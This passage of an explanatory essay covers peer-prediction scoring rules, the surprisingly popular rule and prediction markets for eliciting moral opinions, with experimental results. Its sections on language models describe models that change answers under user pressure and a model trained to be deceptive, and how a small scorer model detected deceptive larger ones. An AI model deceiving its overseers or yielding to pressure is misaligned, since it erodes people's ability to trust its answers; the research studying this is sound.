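Suppose the woman disapproves because her small church teaches that all lying is sinful. She would have learned this whether 60% or 90% of the public approved, so her view is no evidence of which figure is true, and she still thinks the two are equally likely. If everyone else behaves as before, she expects a score of −0.20 from answering honestly and −0.02 from saying "approve", so she does better by lying. In this example, answering honestly gives someone who disapproves the higher expected score only if she assigns the 60% figure a probability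 of at least 62%. The people whose convictions depend least on what society thinks may therefore have the weakest incentive to state them.

People also learn about public opinion from others. Suppose the man has just had lunch with colleagues who were nearly all against hiding the diagnosis, and he now gives the 60% figure a probability of 80%. He still approves, but his expectations now match the woman's, so he would earn more by saying "disapprove". Miller and colleagues discuss a similar problem with employees who know something about their boss's opinion. No score based on the boss's report can separate an employee's own opinion from what the employee expects the boss to think. Miller and colleagues suggest asking people separately about anything else that helps predict others' answers. BTS does ask for a forecast, but its information score rewards the man's answer separately from his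 forecast, so he can lie in the answer and still forecast honestly.

Some moral views may be impossible to reward. Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, argue that every payment rule needs assumptions about what people know because of the problem of expertise, where one person notices a distinction that nobody else does. Suppose a nurse thinks it matters whether a patient once asked to hear bad news, and nobody else has considered this. If the developer asks about a patient who did and a patient who didn't, each of the others will answer both questions the same way. A score based on their answers can't give the nurse a strict reason to answer the two questions differently, although her distinction may be what the developer needs.

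### Two communities with different expectations

The assumption of a common prior is harder to defend in a divided society. Suppose the population consists of an inland and a coastal community of equal size. The same share of people approve in each, and everyone agrees that this share is either 60% or 90%. Inland people grew up among families who kept such secrets, and before considering their own views, they think there is a 90% chance that the share is 90%. Coastal people are used to doctors who tell patients everything, and they put that chance at only 10%. Each community knows the other's estimate and thinks it is mistaken.

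Each person then updates on their own view by Bayes' rule, as before. If everyone is honest, inland people predict 88% approval if they approve and 81% if they disapprove, while coastal people predict 64% and 61%. Putting these predictions into the BTS formula gives the following expected information scores:

| Respondent | Probability that approval is 60% | Saying "approve" | Saying "disapprove" |
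|---|---|---|---|
| Inland, approves | 7% | +0.16 | −0.67 |
| Inland, disapproves | 31% | +0.07 | −0.36 |
| Coastal, approves | 86% | −0.14 | +0.36 |
| Coastal, disapproves | 97% | −0.19 | +0.51 |

Inland people do best by saying "approve" and coastal people by saying "disapprove", whatever they think of the lie. An inland woman who disapproves expects coastal people to pull the collective prediction of approval too low, so she expects "approve" to be the surprisingly common answer. If everyone answers this way, the answers depend only on where people live, and the developer counts 50% approval whether the true figure is 60% or 90%.

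The argument for honesty fails here because people know that others have different expectations. Members of a religious or political minority, for example, usually know that the majority sees society differently. If each community wrongly assumed that everyone shared its prior, its members would still expect honest answers to score highest.

The developer could score each community separately, since people within it share a prior. That requires knowing who belongs to which community and having enough respondents in each. Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, mention another of their methods, which needs no common prior but asks people for a forecast both before and after they receive their signal. This suits a product that people haven't tried yet. Witkowski and Parkes point out that it doesn't suit opinion polls, because respondents already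 have their opinions.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, call the shared prior the biggest barrier to using peer prediction in practice. In their method, a panel of scorers predicts one participant's answer before and after seeing another participant's answer. The more the second participant's answer improves the prediction, the more that participant earns. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is approximately an equilibrium if the participants and scorers are numerous, draw their priors from the same distribution and have a limit on how much they disagree. But the guarantee holds only on average, before participants know which prior they will have. With scorers drawn equally from both communities, an inland woman who disapproves could still gain slightly by saying she approves.

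### When other people may not be honest

Honesty is an equilibrium under BTS, which means it is guaranteed to maximize a person's expected score only if everyone else is honest too. The woman may suspect that many people who share her view will hide it. Suppose half of those who disapprove say "approve", so that reported approval is either 80% or 95%. If everyone foresees this and adjusts their forecasts, the actual and predicted shares of disapproval both fall by half. Her expected score for answering honestly is therefore still +0.17, compared with −0.05 for saying "approve".

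If only she foresees it, the others' forecasts of disapproval will be too high, and she expects to score −0.52 by answering honestly and +0.12 by joining the majority. To choose the best answer, she must therefore judge both how honest people will be and how honest they expect one another to be.

Like matching payments, BTS has equilibria in which the answers contain no information. Suppose everyone tosses a coin to choose an answer and predicts a 50–50 split. In a large group, both answers are as common as predicted, so they score zero, and the forecasts are perfect. Nobody can gain by answering honestly instead. Waggoner and Chen mention remedies such as checking a few answers independently, which is impossible for a moral question without an answer key, and adding participants whom the developer trusts to be honest.

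BTS doesn't reward a group for coordinating on a meaningless answer, as matching payments do. With α = 1, the scores add up to zero whatever people report, so no agreement can raise the group's total. Mytsyk and colleagues also prove that a group whose members all follow the same rule for choosing answers can't earn a higher average information score than they would by being honest. But with α = 1, a group that tosses coins scores as well on average as one that thinks about the question. The developer can favour thinking by choosing a smaller α, so that losses from imperfect forecasts no longer cancel out the information scores that honest respondents earn. In the running example, those scores average about +0.05 if approval is 60% and +0.06 if it is 90%.

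People could also swap the labels. Suppose everyone who approves says "disapprove", everyone who disapproves says "approve", and they all forecast accordingly. Every score is the same as under honesty, but the developer will read 60% approval as 40%. Cvitanić and colleagues show that every strict equilibrium of BTS, meaning one in which any respondent who changed their report would earn less, is either honest or a relabelling of this kind. A mass swap is unlikely when the labels are ordinary words, but it is a greater risk with a vague scale, where a group might use "somewhat acceptable" as a polite way to disapprove.

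### Small groups

Prelec's proof applies to very large groups, and the number of people needed depends on the prior, which the developer doesn't know. Witkowski and Parkes give an example with three people in which one of them expects a score of −0.45 for answering honestly and +0.30 for lying. The running example has the same problem with three respondents, where the small-group version of the score gives the man an expected information score of −0.55 for saying "approve" and +0.94 for saying "disapprove". The formula adds one imaginary vote for each answer to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, and in such a small group these votes make the rarer answer look surprisingly common.

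A national survey is large enough to avoid this, but a developer who scores each community, or each group of specialist annotators, separately may not have enough people. Witkowski and Parkes therefore designed a robust version for any group of three or more. Respondents give the same two reports as in BTS. To score the woman's answer, the developer takes a second person's forecast of approval, y, and moves it in the direction of her answer:

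adjusted forecast = y + δ if she says "approve", or y − δ if she says "disapprove", where δ is the smaller of y and 1 − y

The developer then scores the adjusted forecast against a third person's answer, using a proper scoring rule based on squared errors. If the second person predicts 78% approval, then δ is 22%, so the woman's "approve" would raise the forecast to 100% and her "disapprove" would lower it to 56%. She expects 0.74 points if she answers honestly and 0.66 if she says "approve", while the man expects 0.78 if he answers honestly and 0.75 if he lies. The developer also scores each person's own forecast separately to keep the forecasts honest.

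The robust version never gives a negative score, but it handles only yes-or-no questions and still requires a common prior.

### Scores based on several questions

A developer with many questions can do without forecasts. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called correlated agreement, which corrects for agreement by chance. A respondent gains a point if her answer to one question matches a partner's answer to the same question, and loses a point if it matches the partner's answer to a different question.

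Suppose the developer asks about 20 family dilemmas, and true approval for each is equally likely to be 60% or 90%, so average approval is 75%. On a dilemma where the woman disapproves, her partner agrees with her with a probability of 34% but says "disapprove" on another dilemma with a probability of only 25%. She therefore expects to earn:

- saying "disapprove": 0.34 − 0.25 = +0.09
- saying "approve": 0.66 − 0.75 = −0.09

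A man who approves expects to score +0.03 if he answers honestly and −0.03 if he lies. Someone who always ticks "approve" averages zero, because their answers match the partner's equally often on the same question and on different ones.

This works only if the questions are alike. Suppose the developer mixes the diagnosis question with others that average 40% approval, and everyone knows this. The woman now expects 0.66 − 0.40 = +0.26 for saying "approve" and 0.34 − 0.60 = −0.26 for honestly saying "disapprove". She would earn points just for knowing that hiding a diagnosis is more popular than the other acts. Approval varies so much across moral questions that a developer would have to group them carefully, which requires some knowledge of public opinion.

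### Bonuses that are not proportional to scores

Every calculation so far assumes that people care only about their average score. But employers often pay a bonus only above a certain score, and then answering honestly may not give people the best chance of earning it, even if it gives them the highest average score.

The Peer Truth Serum can reward lying when a bonus depends on reaching a high score. Respondents earn points for matching another person's answer, and the points equal 1 divided by that answer's usual popularity. If 75% of people usually approve, matching on "approve" earns 1.33 points and matching on "disapprove" earns 4. Suppose a man who approves thinks there is a 78% chance that the other person does too. He expects 0.78 × 1.33 = 1.04 points from honesty and 0.22 × 4 = 0.88 from lying. But if the developer pays a bonus only to people who score 4, he can never win it by saying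 "approve" and has a 22% chance if he says "disapprove".

Zhang and colleagues therefore look for scores with a stronger property, *stochastic dominance*. Honesty must give at least as good a chance as any other strategy of reaching every possible threshold t, provided that others are honest:

P(score from honesty ≥ t) ≥ P(score from any other strategy ≥ t), for every t

Anyone who prefers higher scores to lower ones then does best to be honest, no matter how the developer turns scores into pay. Zhang and colleagues found that no existing score had this property without strong assumptions. A simple way to achieve it is to turn scores into lottery tickets for a single prize. If 4 points win the prize for certain and 1.33 points win it one time in three, the man has a 26% chance of winning if he is honest and 22% if he lies. But the added luck makes it harder to tell careful respondents from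 careless ones.

Their own score for yes-or-no questions, *enforced agreement*, loses less. The developer decides in advance how many answers of each kind will count, such as ten of each for 20 questions. If someone approves in 15 cases, the developer flips five of those answers at random before counting her matches with a partner. Someone who always ticks "approve" has half her answers flipped at random, so she matches her partner only by chance. The score requires only that each view is more common among the partners of people who hold it than among the partners of those who don't. With more than two possible answers, enforced agreement still makes honesty best on average but no longer guarantees stochastic dominance.

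Yu (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, extends the idea to rankings, the form in which many RLHF annotators give their judgments. Respondents earn more when they put more pairs of options in the same order as a randomly chosen peer. Yu proves that honesty is stochastically dominant under a family of statistical models, including the Mallows model, in which everyone's ranking is a noisy copy of one central ranking. The Mallows model fits people judging the same quality imperfectly better than it fits two moral camps with opposite rankings, since someone in the smaller camp may know that most people disagree with her.

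### Training a model with these scores

Researchers have also used peer prediction to train language models directly. Mytsyk and colleagues asked a model true-or-false questions while a user pressed it to give a particular answer. For every question, they sampled a group of responses, each with an answer and a forecast of the group's answers, and used the BTS score as the training reward. The share of answers that the model changed under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

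The robust version of BTS did not produce this improvement, but the Peer Truth Serum did. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the improvement comes from rewarding rarer answers more. They note that the score elicits the model's existing beliefs, which may be wrong. Qiu and colleagues used their own score to restore most of the truthfulness of a model that earlier training had made deceptive. Both teams could check the effect because their questions had known answers.

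### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

A developer can also use the same two questions to choose an answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes the *surprisingly popular* rule, under which the developer would pick whichever answer is more popular than respondents predicted.

Its standard example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg and expect many people to get it wrong. The average predicted share of "yes" answers is therefore higher than the actual share, so the correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular.

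Prelec and colleagues explain this with the figures from the running example. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would if it weren't. A majority says yes in both cases. But people who don't know which case is real will predict a yes share between 60% and 90%, so the actual share falls below the average prediction if the answer is no and above it if the answer is yes. Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule finds the best answer the evidence allows if respondents reason this way. They also prove that no method using only votes and people's confidence in their votes can do so in every case.

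In the running example, if 60% approve of hiding the diagnosis, the average forecast of approval is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66% = 73%. "Disapprove" is surprisingly popular because 40% of people choose it and the average forecast is only 27%, so the rule picks it over the majority's answer. If 90% approve, the average forecast of approval is 77%, so the rule picks "approve".

Respondents who want a particular answer to win can cheat by forecasting a low share for it, so that its actual share looks surprisingly high. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people according to their BTS scores to discourage this.

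### Success on factual questions

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items and found that it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The items included questions about state capitals and general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists judged for malignancy, and artworks for which art professionals and students guessed whether the price was above $30,000. The rule made 48% fewer errors on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge, partly because people mostly predicted a nearly even split on the general-knowledge questions, which left the rule few chances to overturn the majority.

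Forecasts of future events gave smaller gains. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, compared it with a simple majority in three experiments:

| Prediction | Respondents | Majority correct | Surprisingly popular correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 American football games | All students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| 216 American football games | Students who did best on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
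| 110 elections in 2018 | All respondents | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| 110 elections in 2018 | Respondents who did best on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games | Mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The differences come to a few games or elections in each case, but they suggest that the rule helps most when some respondents have expertise. The researchers could identify experts with a quiz. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) describes a method that finds expertise without a quiz, by using forecasts of other people's forecasts. It outperformed existing methods on 500 problems with two possible answers. Developers have no agreed quiz for moral expertise, and a test of the rule on moral questions would need an answer key to show that the people it favoured were right.

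Prelec and colleagues suggest that the rule could also settle legal disputes and questions of artistic merit. But for art they tested the rule only on guesses about price, which they could check against the market. They also asked respondents whether they liked each work and how many others would like it, but left those answers out of the paper.

The rule picks the right answer about Philadelphia because the true answer affects how many people say yes. Some people have learned that Harrisburg is the capital, and they would not have learned it if it were false. Applying the rule to the diagnosis requires a similar assumption, that 60% of people would approve if helping were wrong and 90% if it were right. A moral realist who believes that people can perceive moral facts might accept some version of this assumption. But the difference between 60% and 90% might equally depend on how religious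 people are or how the developer worded the question. In that case, a surprisingly popular "disapprove" means only that more people object than people predicted.

People may misjudge one another's views for reasons unrelated to which view is right. In the Saudi survey described earlier, men underestimated support for women working outside the home, so the rule would have picked support. Suppose instead that 30% of people privately think employers may refuse to hire members of an ethnic minority, but they keep quiet about it, and the average forecast of their share is 10%. If they answer honestly in a private survey, the rule will pick their view, even though 70% of the population disagrees. In both cases, the rule picks the view whose support people most underestimate, which may be a neglected insight or a prejudice they were ashamed to voice.

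## Whether truth-telling scores change answers to moral questions

In theory, an honest answer maximises a respondent's expected score under the Bayesian Truth Serum (BTS) if respondents share a prior and expect one another to be honest. To test whether BTS makes real people more honest, researchers need a way to recognise honest answers. They have one for questions about coin flips or invented brand names, but not for moral questions such as whether torture is permissible.

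### Experiments that favour the score

In 2013 Ray Weaver and Dražen Prelec showed people lists of items, such as brand names and scientific terms, and asked which they recognised. A third of the items did not exist, so the researchers could catch false claims. People paid according to their BTS scores claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items than control groups did, even when they could also earn money by exaggerating. In one test with 27 people, the researchers did not explain the payments or ask for honesty, but participants still became more truthful as they learned what they had earned.

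Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec had no such check in 2012, when they asked psychologists in an anonymous survey whether they had engaged in questionable research practices. The BTS group admitted to more of them than the control group did. This suggests greater honesty only if nearly everyone who misreports their conduct is hiding bad behaviour rather than confessing to something they haven't done. *More is not always better* (2018) describes an experiment that avoids this assumption. Its 6,505 participants played dice games in which cheating paid, and then answered a question about whether they had cheated. The researchers could observe cheating in one game and estimate it from the laws of chance in the other, which let them separate false denials from false confessions.

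The assumption is even less safe for moral views. One person may be ashamed to admit that they approve of lying to a dying parent, and another may be ashamed to admit that they disapprove, because it could seem cold. If BTS changed the approval rate, the developer couldn't tell from the direction of the change whether people had become more honest.

*Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) measured the honesty of groups, not individuals. Participants privately flipped a coin five times and earned 1 cent for each head they reported. Honest reports would have contained about 50% tails, but the 2,032 people in the control group reported 43%, and the 1,822 in the Bayesian truth serum (BTS) group reported 47%. If people lied only by reporting tails as heads, the control group misreported 14% of its tails and the BTS group 6%.

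A second experiment used dice and paid 1 cent for every point reported. Frank and colleagues measured how far the reports were from an even spread over the six numbers, using a statistic that would rarely exceed 11 by chance if everyone were honest. The statistic was 387 in the control group and 148 in the BTS group. In another BTS group, whose members could see the current information score of each answer, it was 101, not significantly lower. BTS reduced cheating, but much of it remained. Raising the control group's pay to match the BTS group's did not make people more honest, so the extra money alone doesn't explain the improvement.

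The BTS formula probably doesn't explain the change in behaviour either. Someone whose coin lands on tails learns nothing about how other people's coins landed. If everyone is honest, they should all predict 50% tails, about half the reports will be tails, and both answers will score roughly zero. People who reported more heads did expect more heads from others, as BTS requires, but this may be because people who cheat expect others to cheat too. Frank and colleagues accept that the threat of an algorithm that measures honesty may have been enough to change behaviour, and that "the threat of an angry god" might have worked as well.

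Their third experiment was closer to an opinion survey. Workers chose their own fee for a quiz, from 10 cents to $1, and no one could tell which fee was honest. Fewer workers asked for the full dollar under BTS. In all three experiments, participants all had an incentive to misreport in the same direction. Frank and colleagues did not test the score on politically divisive questions, where people may have reasons to misreport in opposite directions.

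### Answers to philosophical questions

*Experimental Philosophy and the Incentivisation Challenge* (Schoenegger, 2021) tested BTS on seven questions from published philosophical surveys. The analysis covered 402 people recruited online. The 191 in the control group received £0.75. The other 211 received the same payment and read that an algorithm would assess their honesty and that the top third would receive a £1 bonus. They also predicted how others would answer each question.

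BTS did not significantly change answers to the two questions that asked for a clear moral judgment. One asked whether it is permissible to torture a terrorist who knows how to defuse a bomb that will otherwise kill thousands, and the other asked whether a woman is morally responsible for ramming her neighbour's car when a brain tumour had left her unable to control her rage. Chance alone would produce differences at least as large as those Schoenegger found about 21% of the time for torture and 45% for responsibility.

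Answers did change on four other questions:

- whether someone knows how to change a lightbulb if he picked the only accurate manual by luck
- whether a message urging people to pay their taxes restricts their freedom of choice
- whether a claim is true if it reports how the world is
- whether a man's decisions make a difference if earlier events determine them

None of these questions asked whether an act was right or wrong. Schoenegger's main test treated the control group's answers as an exact benchmark, although another control group would have answered slightly differently. A test that allowed for chance in both groups found significant changes only on the lightbulb and truth questions. Answers moved towards the middle of the scale on the lightbulb question and towards the ends on truth and determinism. Schoenegger had no way to tell whether the new answers were more honest.

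The BTS group spent an average of 13.6 minutes on the survey, compared with 8.3 minutes for the control group, mainly because they also had to predict other people's answers. Someone who has to estimate how many people would approve of torture may start to think about why people would approve, and then answer differently for reasons unrelated to the bonus.

Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022), in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, repeated the experiment to separate these possible causes. Theirs was a registered report, which means that reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected any data. They assigned 706 people at random to four groups, all with a base payment of £1.15:

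| Group | People | When they predicted others' answers | £1 bonus for the top third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary payment | 178 | After finishing all seven questions | No |
| Extra money | 185 | After finishing all seven questions | Yes, for "quality" |
| Prediction | 173 | With each question | No |
| BTS | 170 | With each question | Yes, for honesty |

None of the seven questions showed a significant difference between BTS and ordinary payment. The modesty question came closest, just missing the significance threshold of 0.007, which the researchers had set to allow for running seven tests. The average effect was 0.087, compared with 0.117 in the first experiment, on a scale from 0 (the two groups had identical distributions of answers) to 1 (they differed as much as possible).

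This measure can't be negative, so even two groups with the same views will usually score above zero, and an average of 0.087 doesn't by itself show an effect. The test that allows for chance in both groups has a statistic that averages about 6 when only chance separates them. Across the seven questions it averaged about 4, so the BTS and ordinary groups were no further apart than two random samples from the same population would be.

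The prediction task may have had some effect. People who also predicted others' answers, with no bonus, answered the question about truth differently from the ordinary group. But Schoenegger and Verheyen had not planned this comparison, and the difference disappeared in the stricter test. If the effect is real, a developer who uses BTS may change people's moral answers just by asking what others think.

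### Sensitive questions

Another registered report, *Does Truth Pay?* (Neville and Williams, 2025), covered subjects on which people seemed more likely to hide their views. The 877 participants rated ten statements about group equality, sexism and age, such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups". The researchers assumed that many people who agreed would be reluctant to admit it, so they predicted that BTS would raise agreement.

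Agreement fell instead. On a scale from 10 to 50, where higher scores mean more agreement with the objectionable view, the ordinary group averaged 25.0 and the two BTS groups averaged 23.1 and 22.9, a gap of about 2 points, or roughly a third of the typical spread between individuals. Neville and Williams had planned to test only for a rise, so formally they found no support for their prediction, but a fall this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. All three groups predicted others' answers, so the prediction task can't explain the difference.

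BTS may have made people less honest. Participants who know that an algorithm is judging them may take more care to give a respectable answer, especially if they don't know what the algorithm rewards. Or the researchers may have been wrong about which answers people were hiding. Neville and Williams point out that their fairly young participants may have regarded "younger people are usually more productive" as the normal thing to say. BTS might then have encouraged them to think again and disagree. But the BTS groups did not consistently take longer to respond, so response times give little support to this idea.

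The answers fit both explanations, which have opposite implications for a developer. If BTS lowered approval of hiding the diagnosis from 60% to 50%, for example, some people may have stopped pretending to be compassionate or started pretending to be principled.

### Why the effect is hard to find

In all the surveys on philosophical and sensitive questions, participants in the BTS groups read that an algorithm could detect how truthful they were, but not how it worked. As Schoenegger acknowledges, this tests the effect of the instructions, not of the scoring formula. The failed replication therefore shows only that a promise to reward honesty made no detectable difference to these answers. It doesn't contradict Prelec's proof, which concerns people who know what their score depends on and try to maximise it.

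If only the promise of bonuses for high truth-telling scores matters, a researcher could make that promise and then hand out the bonuses at random. Schoenegger warns against this, because participants who discovered the deception would stop believing such promises. Keeping the promise raised total pay for about 200 people from £210 to £304, an increase of about 45%.

The bonuses were also small. Suppose one false answer would lower someone's chance of winning £1 from 33% to 28%. Answering that question honestly would then earn her an extra 5p on average, which is little compensation for admitting to a view she finds embarrassing, even anonymously.

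The bonus rule can even reward lying. Suppose the diagnosis is the only question, everyone else is honest and the top third of information scores win the bonus, with ties broken at random. If 60% of people approve, "disapprove" scores higher, so the 40% who give that answer share all the bonuses and each has an 83% chance of winning. If 90% approve, "approve" scores higher, and each person who gives it has a 37% chance. The man who approves puts a probability of 60% on the second case, so his chances are:

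- saying "approve": 0.6 × 37% = 22%
- saying "disapprove": 0.4 × 83% = 33%

When a prize goes to the top third of scorers, a participant can do better by lying, even though honesty gives him a higher average score. Adding up scores over several questions weakens this incentive, and participants who don't know the scoring formula can't exploit it. But a developer who publishes the formula should pay participants in proportion to their scores instead.

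Participants may also doubt that the researchers can detect honesty or will pay what they promise. Neville and Williams tested this by splitting the survey into two parts and paying one group its first bonus before the second part began. That group answered much like the other BTS group. Either people already trusted the researchers or an early payment of 50p was not enough to persuade them. Some may have misunderstood the payment, because only 76% of the early-payment group could say what share of participants would receive a bonus, compared with 96% of the other BTS group.

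The replication may have had too few participants to detect a modest effect. If BTS lowered approval on a yes-or-no question from 60% to 50%, a study with 170 people in each group and the replication's strict threshold would detect the change only about one time in five. Schoenegger and Verheyen claim to have found no effect above 0.1 on their scale, but they don't rule out smaller ones. A small sample can't explain Neville and Williams's result, however, because they found a clear difference in the wrong direction.

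The simplest explanation for most of the results is that anonymous participants had little reason to lie about torture or determinism. BTS worked best where researchers had created dishonesty by paying people to cheat. Bonuses for predicting social norms also mattered mostly when people had something to gain from a biased answer. If this explanation is right, BTS would be most useful to a developer whose respondents have a strong motive to misreport, such as annotators who fear losing their jobs, though nobody in these experiments faced that kind of pressure over a moral question.

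### When people know the payment rule

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues ran an online game with more than 3,000 recruits and did explain the payments to them. They used a method related to Miller and colleagues' original peer prediction. It is simpler than BTS because it doesn't ask participants for forecasts. Players imagined being children visiting a house on Halloween. The house was one of two types, which gave out M&M's and gummy bears in different proportions. Each player secretly received one sweet and reported its kind to a clown, who paid the players according to how their reports compared.

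Under one payment rule, two players who both name the first sweet receive $1.50 each, and two who both name the second receive $1.20 each. If their claims differ, one receives $0.30 and the other $0.10. Honesty is an equilibrium and earns an average of $0.91. But players are tempted to always name the first sweet, whichever one they hold, because if everyone does so, they all receive $1.50.

The players could not talk to one another, but they played 20 or 30 rounds in the same small group and could see a summary of earlier claims. Under rules like this one, most players settled on the same answer regardless of which sweet they had received, so their claims revealed nothing about the house. When Gao and colleagues tried payment rules that removed the reward for everyone giving the same answer, players stopped doing that but still didn't become truthful. In a version without peer prediction,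 most players were consistently honest. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) describes the payments in that version as fixed.

The game made strategic play easier than a moral survey would. Its instructions presented a false claim as perfectly acceptable, and players had no convictions about which sweet they were given. Someone who answers one survey question alongside thousands of strangers also has no earlier rounds from which to learn what the others will say. BTS removes part of the temptation to play strategically when α = 1, because a group can't then raise its total score by agreeing on an answer. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) notes that researchers disagree about how often groups abandon the honest equilibrium in practice, but describes the evidence that this matters as compelling.

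Paid annotators are more like Gao and colleagues' players than like survey respondents, because they may work on one project for months and discuss it online, and they can learn which answers pay. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* describes another weakness that Gao and colleagues identified in later work. People can coordinate on a feature of the task that the designer did not intend to ask about. For example, annotators could approve of every short reply and reject every long one. Their answers would then vary from question to question and agree with one another, as honest answers do, but would contain no moral judgment.

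If a developer explains how the score works, respondents can look for ways to exploit it, but without an explanation they have to take the promise on trust. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind and found the evidence that they make people more truthful "limited and generally weak". Lehmann advises against using them yet in science, policy or business, mainly because respondents can't see how their answers affect their pay, and suggests researchers look for simpler methods.

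A simpler method has produced promising results on factual questions. Lehmann describes an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which 1,284 people made forecasts. Some learned they would earn the most by accurately predicting the forecasts of a separate group with an excellent record. Their forecasts were significantly more accurate than those of people with no such incentive. The instruction is easy to follow, and it works if people believe the expert group is usually close to the truth. On the diagnosis question, though, respondents would have to predict what a panel of admired people thinks. The woman who disapproves would have to set aside her own view whenever she expected the panel to approve.

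### Peer prediction with language models

Peer prediction has worked better with language models. Qiu and colleagues used it to make a deceptive model largely truthful again. Their questions came from 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law. The expert, their name for the model that predicted the other models' answers, had only 135 million parameters, while the models it scored had 8 billion.

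The expert's small size was an advantage. A strong expert can largely work out an answer for itself, so another model's answer makes little difference to its prediction, but a weak expert has to rely on that answer, so an honest one helps it a lot and a deceptive one does more damage. Qiu and colleagues found that the method could still tell honest models from deceptive ones that were more than 100 times the expert's size. A language model simply asked to judge the answers did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size.

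Training helps explain why the method works better on models than on people. The algorithm compares high-scoring and low-scoring answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Qiu and colleagues used 120,000 such comparisons. This process does not require the model to understand the score or believe that honest answers score higher. By contrast, a survey respondent reads a paragraph about an algorithm, answers a few questions and learns about any bonus afterwards.

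Researchers could also check that such training worked, because they used questions with known answers. The diagnosis question has no known answer, so if BTS training changed a model's answer from "approve" to "disapprove", the developer would have nothing to check it against.

The correlation between scores and accuracy varied widely by subject, even on questions with an answer key. It was 0.66 across science and technical subjects, 0.33 across other subjects, about 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where models with higher scores tended to be less accurate. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models have more similar expectations about scientific questions, which brings them closer to the shared prior that the theory assumes. Moral questions are unlikely to meet that condition.

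The method can also fail when honest participants are not in the majority. In one test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two of the models were deceptive. The method usually worked better with a much smaller expert. It could fail similarly in a human population if most people with an unpopular moral view hide it, a situation in which a developer would especially want honest answers.

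Peer prediction among models also doesn't measure what people think. If a panel of models scored well and 80% of their answers approved of hiding the diagnosis, the developer would have learned about the models, whose answers depend on their training data and the feedback companies gave them. The approval rate among people could still be 60% or 90%, and the developer would have to ask people to find out.

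## Markets on moral questions

A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, such as a candidate winning an election. Traders who think the price is too low buy and those who think it is too high sell, so the price comes to reflect what they collectively expect. *Bayesian markets to elicit private information* (Baillon, 2017) notes that these markets have predicted elections better than polls.

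A market on an election can pay out once the winner is known, but no event will ever reveal whether lying to hide the diagnosis is wrong. A developer who runs a market on that question therefore needs a resolution rule, which specifies the outcome that contracts pay out on. Traders will try to predict that outcome, whatever they think about the lie.

### From beliefs to a price

Suppose a contract pays $1 if, by the end of the year, a national medical association tells doctors to stop helping families hide a diagnosis, and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks this has a 60% chance of happening should buy at any price below 60 cents and sell at any price above it.

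In a small market, a trader may find nobody to trade with. Many markets therefore use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell and adjusts its price after each trade. One popular formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson describes in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007). If traders hold y "yes" contracts and n "no" contracts, then:

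C = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

price of "yes" = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

A trade costs the amount by which it raises C. The organiser chooses b, and a larger b means it takes more money to move the price.

Let b be $100. Before anyone trades, the price is 50 cents. A woman who thinks the probability is 60% buys "yes" contracts until the price reaches 60 cents, which takes 100 × ln(0.6/0.4), or about 40.5 contracts. They cost her $22.31, about 55 cents each. She gains $18.23 if the association acts and loses $22.31 if it doesn't, so her expected profit is:

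0.6 × $18.23 − 0.4 × $22.31 = $2.01

If she stopped at 55 cents, she would expect to make only $1.50, and if she pushed the price to 70 cents, she would expect to lose 24 cents. She does best by moving the price to the probability she believes is right. The organiser can lose at most b × ln 2, or about $69, no matter how many people trade.

Her opinion of the lie doesn't affect any of this. She could think doctors should help these families and still make money by predicting that the association will disagree.

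### Betting on a survey

The developer could instead pay 1 cent for each percentage point of approval in a large survey. In the running example, everyone starts out expecting 75% approval, so the price should open at 75 cents. The man who approves of hiding the diagnosis values the contract at 78 cents, and the woman who disapproves values it at 66 cents.

If traders learn from one another's trades, the price can end up outside that range. Suppose they trade one at a time, and each can work out the earlier traders' views from how the price moved. After five traders, three of whom approve, Bayes' rule gives a price of about 65 cents. After ten traders, six of whom approve, it gives 61. With hundreds of traders, the price would settle at 60 cents, the true level of approval, even though no trader would have expected less than 66% based on their own view alone.

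Real traders don't always manage this. In *An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science*, participants who each knew only some of the evidence had to work out the order in which three genes activate one another. In three of six markets, the price gave a worse forecast than the average belief of imaginary people who had the same evidence and reasoned correctly but never traded. In the running example, that average is 73%. Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, report that the prices in the experiment were accurate when all the evidence was public. *Aggregation mechanisms for crowd predictions* points out that traders may also withhold information for a while to profit from it later.

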